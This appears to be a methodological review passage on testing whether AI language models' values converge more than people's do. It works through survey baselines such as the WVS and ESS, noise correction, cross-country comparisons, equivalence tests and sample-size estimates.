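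The evidence suggests that models are more alike than people in their individual choices and in the reasons they give. It is much weaker for underlying priorities. The largest gap there comes from the least balanced comparison, and the only study that formally tested variety found no clear difference.

### What a fair comparison needs

People and models should answer the same questions in the same format, because even a small change in wording can greatly change the answers. Parikh found that models said "diamond" 30% of the time when asked to name a gemstone, but 88% of the time when asked for a precious stone, the wording in the human study. Parikh therefore reran six categories with the human study's wording on the 44 models from the earlier versions of the census.

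The number of answers per respondent should match as well. The table shows how far each study was from this.

| Study | Answers from each model | Answers from each person | Difference in the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandak and colleagues | 10 per case | 1 per case | Models wrote advice, physicians ticked an option |
| Huang and colleagues | 75,000 in most cases | 107 | Each person saw a small sample of the questions |
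| Machidon and colleagues | 1 per item | 1 per item, for about 300 of the 500 items | Almost none |
| Parikh | 8 per category | 1 per category | People went on to list more examples |
| Russo and colleagues | About 32 per dilemma | Usually 1 per dilemma | Models read rewritten dilemmas |
| Lau and colleagues | 10 sets of ratings | 1 set of ratings | "As an AI model" or "As an AI user" |

When a study has several answers to each question from each model but only one from each person, the researcher can keep one random answer per question from each model, calculate the similarity, and repeat this with other random draws. This equalises the number of answers but not their consistency, because the discarded answers were mostly the same as the ones kept. The researcher should therefore ask people some of the questions twice, preferably some days apart so that they don't answer from memory, and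 use the results to correct for noise.

Participants must also answer the questions themselves rather than use a language model. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran surveys in mid-2025 with 250 participants and recorded their typing and pasting. Under 10% of participants on Prolific, a platform that recruits people for research, seemed to have used a language model for at least one written answer, compared with over 80% on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They found no sign of AI use in the Prolific group that they asked not to use it.

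Participants who submit a model's answers as their own would make people look more like models and more like one another, hiding a real difference between the groups. Suppose that people correlate with one another at 0.3 and with models at 0.4, and that two answers taken from models correlate at 0.9. The average correlation in the human sample rises only to 0.32 if 10% of participants submit a model's answers, but to 0.72 if 80% do.

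Chatbot use is harder to detect in multiple-choice surveys, because someone who clicks the option that a chatbot recommends leaves no pasted text. AI agents that complete whole surveys are a newer problem. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a test in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video-based attention check, compared with 17% of AI agents. Parikh's human data avoid both problems because they predate chatbots by nearly two decades.

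Finally, both groups must be large enough to reveal a difference. In VALUEPRISM, most of the uncertainty comes from the models. The confidence intervals imply a standard error of about 0.023 for the models' average divergence and 0.014 for the physicians'. Adding more physicians could reduce the standard error of the difference only from 0.027 to 0.023. To have an 80% chance of detecting that models are a third less varied than physicians, a study would need about four times as many of both, or 48 models and 100 physicians. Few developers train their own models from scratch, so many of the 48 models would be closely related.

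A researcher who wants to describe only these 12 models, not models in general, can treat them as the whole population, so they add no sampling error. The interval for the difference then shrinks to about −0.042 to 0.014, before allowing for the choice of cases. This interval still includes both no difference and models that are 37% less varied than physicians.

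## Demographic groups and countries as reference distributions

Panels of 25 physicians or 47 volunteers are too small to show how values vary across a society. Tens of thousands of people have answered the same questions in international surveys, so researchers can compare models with individuals, demographic groups or countries. These comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same models, because individuals differ from one another much more than countries do.

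### The two main surveys

The World Values Survey (WVS) has asked people about religion, family, politics and morality since 1981. For its seventh wave, between 2017 and 2022, interviewers asked samples of the general population 290 questions in local languages. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) acknowledges that these data are ageing but calls them among the most recent and comprehensive available. The European Social Survey (ESS) began in 2002. Its eleventh wave surveyed 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024.

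To compare a model with these people, researchers give it the same question and rating scale, repeat the prompt perhaps 20 times, and take the average or most common answer. Two 2023 studies are the usual starting points. Santurkar and colleagues compared models' opinions with those of US demographic groups, while Durmus and colleagues compared them with those of different countries. Wightman, Bied and De Bie point out in *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) that most later work has compared models with countries.

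### Where models sit and how far they spread

Survey data can show how models compare with countries and how much the models differ from one another, but the first doesn't determine the second. Twenty models could all be closer to Sweden than to any other country and still disagree as much as twenty Swedes do. They could also be at the centre of world opinion, with no cultural lean, and be nearly identical.

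A model's distance from the human average mixes position with spread. Over a group of models:

average squared distance from the human average = (distance between the models' average and the human average)² + variance among the models

An average squared distance of 1 could mean that the models' average equals people's and the models have a variance of 1. If people's variance is also 1, the models haven't converged. The same distance could also mean that the models' average is 0.98 away from people's and the models' variance is only 0.04, in which case the models have converged on an unusual position.

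### The yardstick decides the verdict

Suppose people's answers on some scale have a variance of 1 worldwide, of which 0.1 is variance between country averages and 0.9 is variance among people within countries. Twelve models answer the same question with a variance of 0.25.

| Compared with | Variance | Standard deviation | The models are |
|---|---|---|---|
| People worldwide | 1.0 | 1.00 | More uniform, with a quarter of the variance |
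| People within one country | 0.9 | 0.95 | More uniform, with 28% of the variance |
| Country averages | 0.1 | 0.32 | More varied, with 2.5 times the variance |

One paper could correctly report that models are far more uniform than people, and another could correctly report that they are far more diverse than the world's cultures.

Whether models vary more or less than countries depends on the share of variance among people that lies between countries. Published estimates of that share range from about 2% to as much as 36% for certain aspects of life. At 2%, the variance among the models in the example would be more than 12 times the variance between countries. At 36%, the models would vary less than countries, as well as less than individual people.

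Values in the narrow sense seem to vary less between countries than the idea of national culture suggests. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three datasets, including WVS samples of 84,887 people in 62 countries, and found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. Only conformity values seemed likely to be shared within a culture but not between cultures.

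The share depends heavily on the topic. *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* covers 243 variables and 147,260 people in 88 countries. Religious values, sexuality and beliefs about outsiders varied considerably across cultures, while economic values and the qualities people want in children varied less. Saucier and colleagues (2014) also found large differences in religion and family roles, and moderate ones in moral foundations. The countries used as a reference will therefore differ more from one another when a study asks models about religion and sex than when it asks about economic values.

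Noise in people's answers lowers the share too. Suppose the total variance is 1, and 0.4 of it comes from people who would answer differently on another day. This noise mostly cancels in an average over a thousand people, so the variance between countries stays near 0.1. But the stable variance is only 0.6, so the countries' share of it is 17%, compared with 10% of the total. Averaging 20 answers from each model removes most of this kind of noise, so the models' variance of 0.25 should also be compared with 0.6. It is then 42% of people's variance instead of 25%.

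### Why averages agree with one another

Averages resemble one another even when the people behind them don't. Suppose two people's value profiles correlate at r. Each profile then consists of a shared part with variance r and a personal part with variance 1 − r. Averaging n people leaves the shared part alone and divides the variance of the personal part by n. The expected correlation between the averages of two separate groups is therefore:

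r_averages = r / [r + (1 − r)/n]

With r = 0.3 and n = 100, the correlation between the groups is 0.3/0.307, or 0.98. The formula is Spearman–Brown again, with people in place of repeated measurements. Two random groups of 100 people look almost identical, although two members of either group have a correlation of only 0.3.

Averaging also raises the correlation between countries, although countries differ by more than random groups do. Suppose that everyone in the world shares a component of their values with variance 0.25, compatriots share a further component with variance 0.05, and the remaining 0.70 is personal. The values of two people from different countries correlate at 0.25, but the averages of 1,000 people from each country correlate at 0.25/0.3007, or 0.83. A heat map of country averages would therefore show strong similarity everywhere, but it would be wrong to conclude that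 the world's people have nearly the same values.

The correlation between a person and an average is typically higher than between two people and lower than between two averages. If people correlate with each other at 0.3, one person correlates with the average of 100 others at 0.54, and a larger sample can raise this to at most √0.3, or about 0.55. *Cultural Normativity Index* (Vader, 2025) measures how closely each person approximates the average of their society. Researchers could calculate the same index for models to see where they fall among people.

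### Whether a model resembles a person or an average

Two models can correlate at 0.81 just because each correlates with the human average at 0.9. By comparison, two people correlate at 0.3, and the averages of two random groups of 100 people correlate at 0.98. Whether the models have strongly converged therefore depends on whether a model is more like a person or an average of many people.

There are good reasons to think of a model as an average. It learned from text by a vast number of people, and most of the models that Lau and colleagues tested were closer to the human average than the median person was. Models that each give the typical answer will be very uniform, for the same reason that averages vary less than individuals do. But a user receives one answer, not a distribution, and if many people take advice from a few models, the relevant comparison is with the variety of advice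 that individuals would have given.

A model could also stand for a whole population, with its different answers representing different people. *Carefully Considering Culture* (2026) comes close to this. It crosses ten models with six prompts and sets the 60 resulting rows of answers beside the rows from WVS respondents. But rows from the same model are not independent. If each model's answers to the six prompts correlate at 0.8, the 60 rows are equivalent to about 12 independent respondents.

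Models asked to impersonate people from different countries vary their answers too little. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compares four models' estimates of social norms with survey results for 150 scenarios. The standard deviation between societies in GPT-5's estimates was 49% of that in the survey results, which means the variance was about a quarter as large. A human baseline built from simulated respondents could therefore greatly understate the differences between societies, which would make real differences between models look large by comparison.

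The best human baseline depends on the question. Individuals are better for testing whether AI reduces the variety of views that people encounter, while countries are better for testing whether models from different developers are as distinct as national cultures. A study that compares models' averages with single human answers should at least report how averages of people would have scored.

### Ten Chinese and ten American models

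Comparing models from different countries can test whether their values follow the developer's culture. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) gave two surveys to ten models from Chinese companies and ten from American ones, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, and compared their answers with those of Chinese and American people. One survey was the second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements on care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity, with answers from 517 Chinese and 515 American participants. The other consisted of 19 WVS questions about whether actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism can be justified, with answers from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents.

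Each model answered every item 20 times in each condition. The researchers averaged the 20 answers, standardised each respondent's ratings to a mean of zero, and calculated the cosine similarity between every person and every model. After this standardisation, the cosine is a Pearson correlation.

All 20 models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. In the World Values Survey regression, models' similarity to Chinese respondents was on average 0.30 lower than their similarity to American respondents. The interaction between the respondents' nationality and the model's origin was 0.03. Under the study's coding, this means the gap was about 0.315 for American models and 0.285 for Chinese ones, or roughly a tenth smaller for the Chinese models. On the moral foundations survey, the interaction was not significant (p > 0.7).

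The main result is a large gap that appeared in every model. The small interaction is less certain than its p-value suggests, because the analysis included few models, despite having thousands of respondents. It excluded five models that refused some WVS items in all 20 attempts, which left eight Chinese and seven American models. Shuffling the country labels among those 15 would show how often an interaction of 0.03 arises by chance.

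Haslett and colleagues also compared human respondents with one another. On the WVS, the average Chinese profile was closer to individual Chinese respondents than to individual Americans, as one would expect. On the moral foundations survey, it was slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese respondents.

This could happen if the American participants varied less than the Chinese participants. Suppose the two national averages correlate at 0.9, and an individual American correlates with the American average at 0.6, and so with the Chinese average at about 0.54. If an individual Chinese participant correlates with the Chinese average at 0.50, the Chinese average will look more American than Chinese, because it correlates more strongly with individual Americans. Members of a group with less personal variation correlate more strongly with any profile near the common consensus,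 so the same effect could explain part of any model's apparent closeness to Americans.

But it can't be the whole explanation, because in a follow-up analysis each of the 20 models tilted towards Americans substantially more than the Chinese average did. This is a good use of a human baseline, because without it the full gap on the moral foundations survey would have counted as American bias in the models.

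A few topics account for much of the tilt. Removing the questions about care narrowed the 0.175 gap on the moral foundations survey by 0.056, about a third. On the WVS, the questions that contributed most were about homosexuality, corporal punishment, casual sex and wrongly claiming government benefits. Two of these are about sex, one of the areas where countries differ most, so a different set of questions could produce a much smaller gap.

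Prompts shifted the models' answers more than the models' origin did. Haslett and colleagues also ran the surveys in both languages and told models that they were Chinese or American. Their WVS coefficients, 0.042 for a matching language and 0.038 for a matching nationality, imply that switching both the survey language and the assigned identity from American English to Chinese narrows the 0.30 gap by about 0.16, or around half, although they conclude that these prompts did little to reduce the tilt toward American answers. The models still answered more like Americans, but their positions on a map would depend on the prompt.

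Han and Liu, in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*, found an even stronger effect of language. They asked GPT, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama models 260 WVS items in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese, and the answers clustered by language more than by model. Two models asked in the same language may therefore give more similar answers than one model asked in two languages.

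Haslett and colleagues' result is indirect evidence of convergence. Models from two rival countries lean the same way, which would be surprising if each developer passed on its own society's values. But the study compared models with people, so it doesn't show how close the models are to one another. The researchers suggest that the shared lean may come from English training data, training for harmlessness, and the use of American models' outputs to train Chinese ones, but they couldn't check this because they had no access to the training data.

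### Country against class, religion and education

A country is only one of the groups to which a person belongs. Wightman and colleagues used the ESS to separate it from 15 other characteristics, including education, income, religion and age. They put value-related questions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and took each model's most common answer from 20 attempts. For a person p, a model m and a question q with R answer options, the alignment score is:

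A = 1 − |a_p − a_m| / R

Averaging over questions gives one score for each person-model pair. People with more education and higher incomes scored higher, as did less religious people. Protestants scored 0.051 higher than Muslims, and women scored 0.0095 higher than men. The largest gap was 0.0896, between Sweden and Bulgaria.

The gap between countries is wider than the gap between groups defined by any single social characteristic, but the comparison is biased towards this result because there are 30 countries, and the distance between the highest and lowest averages tends to grow with the number of groups. If group averages were equally spread out in both cases, the expected range would be about 3.6 times as wide for 30 groups as for two.

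The share of variance that each characteristic predicts is a fairer measure. Country alone predicted 7.3% of the variation in people's alignment with Mistral Large, 27.8% with Claude Opus 4.6, and 15% to 22% with the other eight models. Country predicted at least as much as all 15 social characteristics together. Combined, country and social characteristics predicted 27.8% to 42.8%, so neither can replace the other.

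Countries might differ only because some have more graduates or more religious people. To test this, Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country's respondents to give every country roughly the same social make-up. The standard deviation of the country averages barely changed. It fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294 for Claude Opus 4.6, and by no more than 0.0025 for any model.

The relative importance of country and social characteristics depended on the questions. On 21 items about basic values, such as how much the respondent resembles a person with a certain trait, country predicted much less than social characteristics did for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models. The wider set includes opinions on climate change, the European Union and gay rights, which may reflect national politics and media. Wightman and colleagues conclude that neither the narrower nor the wider definition of values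 is more correct. The choice affects how demanding a comparison with countries will be in a study of convergence.

These percentages measure how well people match a model, not how much human values vary between countries. The levels of the scores also need a baseline. On a 0-to-10 scale, if people answered at random, a model that always answered 5 would average 0.75, one that also answered at random would average 0.67, and one that always answered 0 would average 0.55. The ten models' actual averages on the shared questions cover almost the same range, from 0.581 to 0.745.

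Claude Opus 4.7 has the highest score, but Wightman and colleagues describe it as one of two models that tend to answer near the middle. Its score may therefore reflect caution more than shared values. The researchers also checked whether people's own tendency to give extreme answers explained the differences between groups, but it did not explain the main pattern.

Similar groups matched best across models, which suggests that the models lean towards the views of richer, more educated and more western Europeans. But two models can both be closer to Swedes than to Bulgarians and still disagree on most individual questions.

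### Five human value types

The strongest recent claim of convergence against a worldwide human sample comes from Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*. They queried 106 models 150,000 times each and placed the answers in a space with ten dimensions, one for each of Schwartz's basic values. They placed about 95,000 WVS respondents in the same space and sorted them into five types by cluster analysis:

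| Human type | Share of respondents | Distance from the average person |
|---|---|---|
| Curious Idealist | 37.1% | 0.171 |
| Quiet Conformist | 24.4% | 0.499 |
| Conventional Authority | 14.4% | 0.316 |
| Driven Achiever | 13.7% | 0.322 |
| Dynamic Challenger | 10.5% | 0.691 |

Of the 12 closed models the paper lists individually, nine were closest to the Dynamic Challenger, the rarest type, which scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. Zhang and colleagues conclude that advanced models converge on a narrow core of values outside the range of human diversity.

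The evidence that the models occupy an unusual position is stronger than the evidence that they share a narrow core. The closed models' mean distance from the average person was 0.984, compared with a human baseline of 0.527. A model whose nearest type is the Dynamic Challenger may still be far from it, since every model has a nearest type. GPT-5 is 0.974 from the average person, so it must be at least 0.28 from the centre of its nearest type. Six of the nine models are also from OpenAI, so the count is weaker evidence about independent developers than it seems.

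The paper's distances are evidence against the models forming a single tight cluster. Gemini 2.5 Pro is 1.505 from the average person and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 is 0.536, so the two models must be at least 0.969 apart (1.505 − 0.536). The largest distance between any two countries in the study is 0.484, on a measure that is never smaller than the distance between the two countries' averages. The two models are therefore at least twice as far apart as the most distant pair of countries. Even without Gemini, GPT-4o mini (1.138) and Doubao must be at least 0.60 apart.

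Zhang and colleagues also report low "dispersion" for many models, and for 11 models it was below that of any country's population. Dispersion here measures how much a single model's answers vary, so the result shows that a single model does not behave like a population. It does not show that different models share values, because ten models that never varied their answers could still hold ten different sets of values. To support the claim of convergence, the paper would need to compare the distances between models with those between people and between countries.

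### Maps with two axes

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel popularised a map that places the world's countries on two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival values, which emphasise collective basic needs, to self-expression. Tao and colleagues placed five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, among 107 countries and territories on a version of this map, according to EurekAlert!'s *ChatGPT cultural values map*.

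In 2026 *The Economist* placed 25 models on such a map under the heading "Godless hippies". As the investor Tomasz Tunguz describes it, most of the models are in the self-expression half of the map, and many are in its secular corner, far from most countries. The models are also widely spread. GPT-4o, from San Francisco, and DeepSeek R1, from Hangzhou, almost coincide, but DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, from the same company, are at opposite ends of the traditional–secular axis. Grok is on the traditional side, apart from the rest.

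The models share a position on one axis and differ widely on the other. This fits neither the view that all models have the same values nor the view that each developer's models have distinct values. Tunguz attributes the nearly identical models to shared training data and similar human labellers, and the differences to choices in post-training, but the map provides no test of either explanation.

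A model far from every country on the map could still be close to many people, because each country's dot is an average, and averages are less spread out than individuals. If 10% of the variance on each axis lies between countries, the circle that contains 95% of the countries contains only about 26% of the world's people. At 30%, which may be more realistic for axes built around religion and sexuality, it contains about 59%.

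The map also draws its two axes from only ten of the survey's more than 200 questions, as the software project *ai values* explains. GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 could match on those ten and differ on the rest. A change to a single answer could also move a model's dot a long way. Suppose each axis averages five answers that correlate with one another at 0.3 across people. If a model changes one answer by one standard deviation, its dot moves by about 0.30 standard deviations along that axis. Countries typically differ from the world average by about as much, 0.32 standard deviations, when 10% of the variance lies between them.

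### Refusals and questions that change their meaning

The questions that models refuse are often contested ones. In the European study, refusal rates ran from 0.8% for Mistral Large to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7. Wightman and colleagues therefore dropped eight of their 47 questions to compare every model on the same set. Most of the eight concerned controversial topics or specific institutions.

Dropping contested questions can make models look less like people, though the opposite might be expected. GPT-5.5's alignment score was 0.607 on all the questions it answered and 0.581 on the shared set. Studies should report both scores, along with the refusals. If several models refuse the same question, they may share a policy that a comparison of ratings would miss.

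Comparing groups also requires measurement invariance, which means that a question measures the same thing in every group. Without it, people in two countries can hold the same values and still answer differently. Alemán and Woods, cited by Wightman and colleagues, found that the WVS's value scales lack the necessary invariance outside advanced post-industrial democracies. Research on the ESS's basic-values items has found that they are more comparable across Europe. The distance between a model's answers and Sweden's is therefore easier to interpret than the distance between a model's answers and the world average.

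Even perfect invariance among people wouldn't extend to models. One ESS item asks whether respondents would feel ashamed if a close family member were gay. Models have no family, so strong disagreement might reflect a value, a prediction of what a decent person would answer, or a rule from training. Many models have probably also read the WVS questions and the published results. If two models answer these familiar questions by reproducing the same well-known averages from memory, their answers will match.

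## What level of similarity counts as convergence

A fixed cut-off such as 0.8 can give opposite results for the same models on different tests. Huang and colleagues gave ten models a standard values questionnaire as well as their dilemmas. On the questionnaire, Gemini 2.5 Pro's average correlation with the other models was 0.70, while all the remaining pairs were above 0.85. On the dilemmas, every pair was at 0.99 or 1.00. Gemini would meet the cut-off on the dilemmas but not on the questionnaire.

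The score also depends on who is compared with whom, since people typically correlate more strongly with an average than with one another. Gröger and colleagues acknowledge that similarity between neural networks' representations has no true scale, and the same is true of similarity between values. So the threshold has to come from a comparison, and each claim about convergence needs a different comparison.

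### What would establish or refute each claim

| Claim | Comparison | Effect size to report | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models are more alike than chance | Shuffled answers or simulated agents | Average similarity minus the chance level | Any excess over chance is smaller than the margin |
| Models grow more alike with capability | Weaker and stronger models, corrected for noise | Rise in corrected similarity | Any rise is smaller than the margin |
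| Models are more alike than people | Pairs of people who answered the same questions | Average for model pairs minus average for human pairs | Any excess over people is smaller than the margin |

The margin is the smallest difference that would matter, and researchers should set it before they see the data. They can then compare it with a 90% confidence interval for the effect. The data support the claim if the whole interval lies above the margin and refute it if the whole interval lies below. If the interval includes the margin, the result is inconclusive, even when the interval excludes zero. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each side of it corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level, as *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains.

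Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, put several of these comparisons on one scale, though they studied judgements of importance, not values. They had 18 models rank the sentences in 120 web documents and kept each model's top fifth. Their human data were passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. Their score is the share of selected sentences that two parties have in common, minus the share expected from sentence position and length.

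| Pair | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|
| A random selection and any other | Within 0.006 of zero |
| Two readers | 0.040 |
| Two models (median of 153 pairs) | 0.093 |
| GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 | 0.203 |
| One reader, two samples of the same highlights | 0.239 |
| GPT-5.4, asked twice | 0.272 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 shared 62% of the sentences they chose, but position and length account for 42 percentage points of that. The remainder is 5.1 times the readers' figure. This multiple depends on the sampling procedure, because the researchers kept each model's top choices but only a random sample of each reader's highlights. When they sampled the models' choices in the same way, the multiple fell to 3.1. Also, only the models were given an instruction. Studies should therefore report the difference rather than the multiple, which can also become very large when the human figure is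 close to zero.

Nakayashiki and Watanabe also specified in advance which results would count against them. One condition was that a model should agree with itself more than any two different models agree with each other. Two Gemini models violated this condition with an agreement score of 0.289, although that is within sampling error of GPT-5.4's score of 0.272 for agreement with itself.

### A worked example with invented data

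All the numbers in this example are invented. Six developers each contribute two models, one weaker and one stronger. The 12 models and 200 people answer the same 100 items, 40 of which are contested. The average correlation over the 66 pairs of models is 0.62, and the researchers have set a margin of 0.10.

The 95th percentile of the shuffled correlations, which serves as the threshold for chance, is about 0.17 for one pair of models. It is only about 0.02 for the average of all 66 pairs, because chance agreements and disagreements mostly cancel out. The models clearly share some ordering of the items, but they might share only preferences that nearly everyone holds, such as for peace over war.

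If the models' reliability averages 0.9, correcting the correlation of 0.62 for noise gives 0.62/0.9, or 0.69. This estimates how similar the models' stable answers are in this question format. It does not measure their similarity in other formats, and the researchers should not compare it with an uncorrected human figure.

The weaker models correlate with one another at 0.54 and the stronger ones at 0.70. Correcting for their reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.95 gives 0.64 and 0.74, so more than a third of the apparent rise came from noise. The researchers can test the rest by swapping the labels "weaker" and "stronger" within each developer, which gives 64 arrangements and a lowest possible p-value of 0.016. Even a p-value that low would not show that capability caused the rise, since stronger models are usually newer too. Nakayashiki and Watanabe found that pairs of 2026 models agreed about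 three times as much as pairs of 2024 models, but their newer models were also more often large and closed, and they could not separate these explanations.

Human pairs have an average similarity of 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The average model pair is 1.8 standard deviations higher, above about 96% of human pairs if the scores follow a bell curve. But people's answers are noisier, which lowers their measured similarity. If their reliability is 0.7, correcting for noise raises their average to 0.50 and shrinks the gap between models and people from 0.27 to 0.19. The gap would disappear if people's reliability were 0.51.

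Country averages correlate at 0.85, so individual models are less alike than country averages. But averaging removes most personal differences, so this doesn't mean the models vary more than people do. If the twelve models are split into two groups of six, the expected correlation between the group averages is 0.91, compared with 0.76 for two groups of six people.

On the 40 contested items, the average correlation is 0.20 between models and 0.05 between people. For yes/no questions that split respondents evenly, the rate of agreement is (1 + r)/2, so these correlations correspond to agreement on 60% and 52.5% of questions. Much of the overall correlation of 0.62 therefore depends on items where people agree too. The models seem to have modestly more in common than people do, but it would be wrong to call their values nearly identical.

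**Developers.** The uncertainty depends on what the researchers resample:

| Unit resampled | 95% interval for the average of 0.62 |
|---|---|
| Pairs of models | 0.59 to 0.65 |
| Models | 0.52 to 0.72 |
| Developers | 0.49 to 0.75 |

The first interval is too narrow because each model belongs to 11 pairs, so the pairs aren't independent. *Measuring shared responses across subjects using intersubject correlation* (Nastase, Gazzola and colleagues, 2019), a guide to comparing people's brain scans, warns that resampling pairs produces too many false positives. The last interval is the right one for a claim about models in general, but even it may be too narrow, because there are only six developers.

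Resampling developers gives a 90% interval for the gap between models and people of 0.16 to 0.38 before correction for noise and 0.07 to 0.31 after it. Only the uncorrected interval lies entirely above the 0.10 margin. The researchers can therefore say that these models are more alike than people are, but not that the difference reaches the size they decided would matter. If the uncertainty is similar for contested items, the interval there is 0.04 to 0.26, which supports the same conclusion.

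### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

Suppose the models had instead averaged 0.40, which did not differ significantly from people's 0.35. As with the models and physicians in VALUEPRISM, that would not show that the two groups are equally varied. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) gives the example of two small groups whose heart rates do not differ significantly (p = 0.28). Even if we count differences of up to three beats per minute as unimportant, the data can't rule out a larger one.

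Equivalence testing addresses this problem. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual procedure of two one-sided tests. One tests whether the data rule out a difference above the upper margin, and the other tests whether they rule out a difference below the lower margin. If the data rule out both, the groups are equivalent for practical purposes. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the margins. Refuting the claim that models are more alike than people requires only the upper test.

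By this standard, Chandak and colleagues' comparison of models with physicians would support equivalence only if the margin were above roughly 0.058, about half the average divergence between two physicians. Few people would call a difference of that size negligible.

Setting the margin is the hard part. Medical researchers can sometimes base it on differences that patients notice. *Making 'null effects' informative* cites a margin of 9 mm on a 100 mm scale for back pain, chosen because that is the point at which patients say they feel "slightly better" rather than "equal". Researchers could set a margin for AI models in a similar way, by showing people pairs of answers from models of known similarity and asking which pairs seem to give meaningfully different advice.

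Often there is no such anchor. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, a study of 43 countries, found no substantive basis for a margin and used a tenth of a standard deviation. Lakens suggests that researchers in this position set the margin at the smallest effect their sample can reliably detect. This makes a study's limits clear, but it allows researchers with a small sample to declare equivalence using a very wide margin. Another option is to report the narrowest margin that the data support at each error rate, which *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) calls an equivalence curve. Readers can then apply their own margin.

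Equal averages can also hide a real difference. Suppose every pair of people correlates at 0.50, while 12 models form two camps of six, with correlations of 0.90 within each camp and 0.17 between them. Both groups average 0.50. *DTH* (Roy, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that compares the whole distribution of distances within each group. On gut bacteria from patients with two bowel diseases, the test detected a difference in spread (p = 0.024) that tests based on averages missed (p = 0.10 to 0.13). Its shuffles also allow for groups with different centres, which matters here because models and people often differ in their average values.

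### How many models and people a study needs

When the true difference is zero, Lakens gives the approximate number of respondents needed in each group as:

n = 2(z_α + z_{β/2})² / d²

Here d is the margin divided by the standard deviation. For a 5% error rate and 80% power, the two z values are 1.645 and 1.282. A margin of 0.5 standard deviations requires 69 respondents per group, and a margin of 0.2 standard deviations requires 429.

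For an average over pairs, the relevant standard deviation is twice that of respondents' general tendency to agree with others, because both members of a pair contribute. In the invented data, that tendency has a standard deviation of 0.08, which doubles to 0.16. A margin of 0.10 then gives d = 0.625 and n = 44.

| Margin | Equal groups | Models needed with 200 people | Models needed with 1,000 people |
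|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 176 of each | 157 | 97 |
| 0.10 | 44 of each | 25 | 23 |
| 0.20 | 11 of each | 6 | 6 |

These figures are rough, especially in the bottom row, where the samples are too small for the formula to be accurate. They also apply only if models and people are equally similar. If the true difference is 0.05, showing that it is below 0.10 takes about 127 models and 127 people.

Recruiting more people soon stops helping because there are too few independent models. Nakayashiki and Watanabe's 18 models came from 11 developers. If each developer counts once, a study of that size with 200 people could not support a margin narrower than about 0.15.

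Asking the same model more often doesn't solve the problem either. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) found that a model's repeated answers stayed highly consistent even at a setting meant to produce variety.

### The case for each threshold

The chance level is the easiest threshold to defend on technical grounds because it requires no human sample and no opinion about which similarities are harmful. It is also the easiest to exceed, and chance can be defined in several ways. In the highlighting study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 would have appeared to agree far more under a null model that ignored position than under one that included it. Chance is best used as a minimum. A study whose models don't exceed it has no evidence of convergence, but exceeding it is little indication of how much they have converged.

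The human range is a stronger candidate for the main threshold, because "convergence" suggests that models vary less than people do, and because people are the obvious alternative source of advice. But how much people vary depends on the sample and the subject. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) compared how much 67 linguistic features varied in model and human text. The model text tended to vary less than the human text in four types of text but more in spoken conversation.

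A survey may also miss how people behave when they are rewarded for being different. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which people diverged when the payoffs rewarded it, but language models stayed as similar as before. Models could therefore fall within the human range of similarity on a questionnaire but outside it in a market.

A practical threshold for convergence starts from the harm that similarity could cause. If many organisations screen applicants with similar systems, the same people may be rejected everywhere. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces this concern to research on hiring, lending and similar decisions, where shared components can make separate systems exclude the same people. For chatbots, one fear is that millions of users will get the same advice on questions that divide people.

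How much similarity is too much then depends on how many people use each model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three models advise 50%, 30% and 20% of users. Two randomly chosen users have the same model with probability 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38. If a model repeats its own answer 96% of the time and different models agree on 60% of contested yes/no questions, the two users receive the same advice with probability:

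0.38 × 0.96 + 0.62 × 0.60 = 0.74

If different models agreed only as often as people do, at 52.5%, the figure would still be 0.69. If each user had a separate human adviser, it would be 0.525. Most of the increase comes from users sharing a model, and only a little from similarity between models. Chandak and colleagues make the same point about medicine, where a patient usually encounters whichever model the clinic has installed, however varied the other models are.

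The calculation also converts a limit on harm into a threshold for similarity. If two users should receive the same advice no more than 70% of the time, the three models can agree on at most 54% of contested questions, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.08. With ten equally popular models, the limit rises to 67%, or a correlation of 0.34. A correlation of 0.20 would therefore be too high in the first market but acceptable in the second.

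The weakness of a practical threshold is that researchers disagree about the harm. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that using one algorithm everywhere makes systematic exclusion more likely, and they think concerns about people's agency count both for and against doing so. Evidence on chatbots is also mixed. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), people who talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini later had less varied value profiles than a control group. The difference was 39% of the initial spread, partly because the control group became more varied. The study found no evidence that participants moved towards a common ranking of values.

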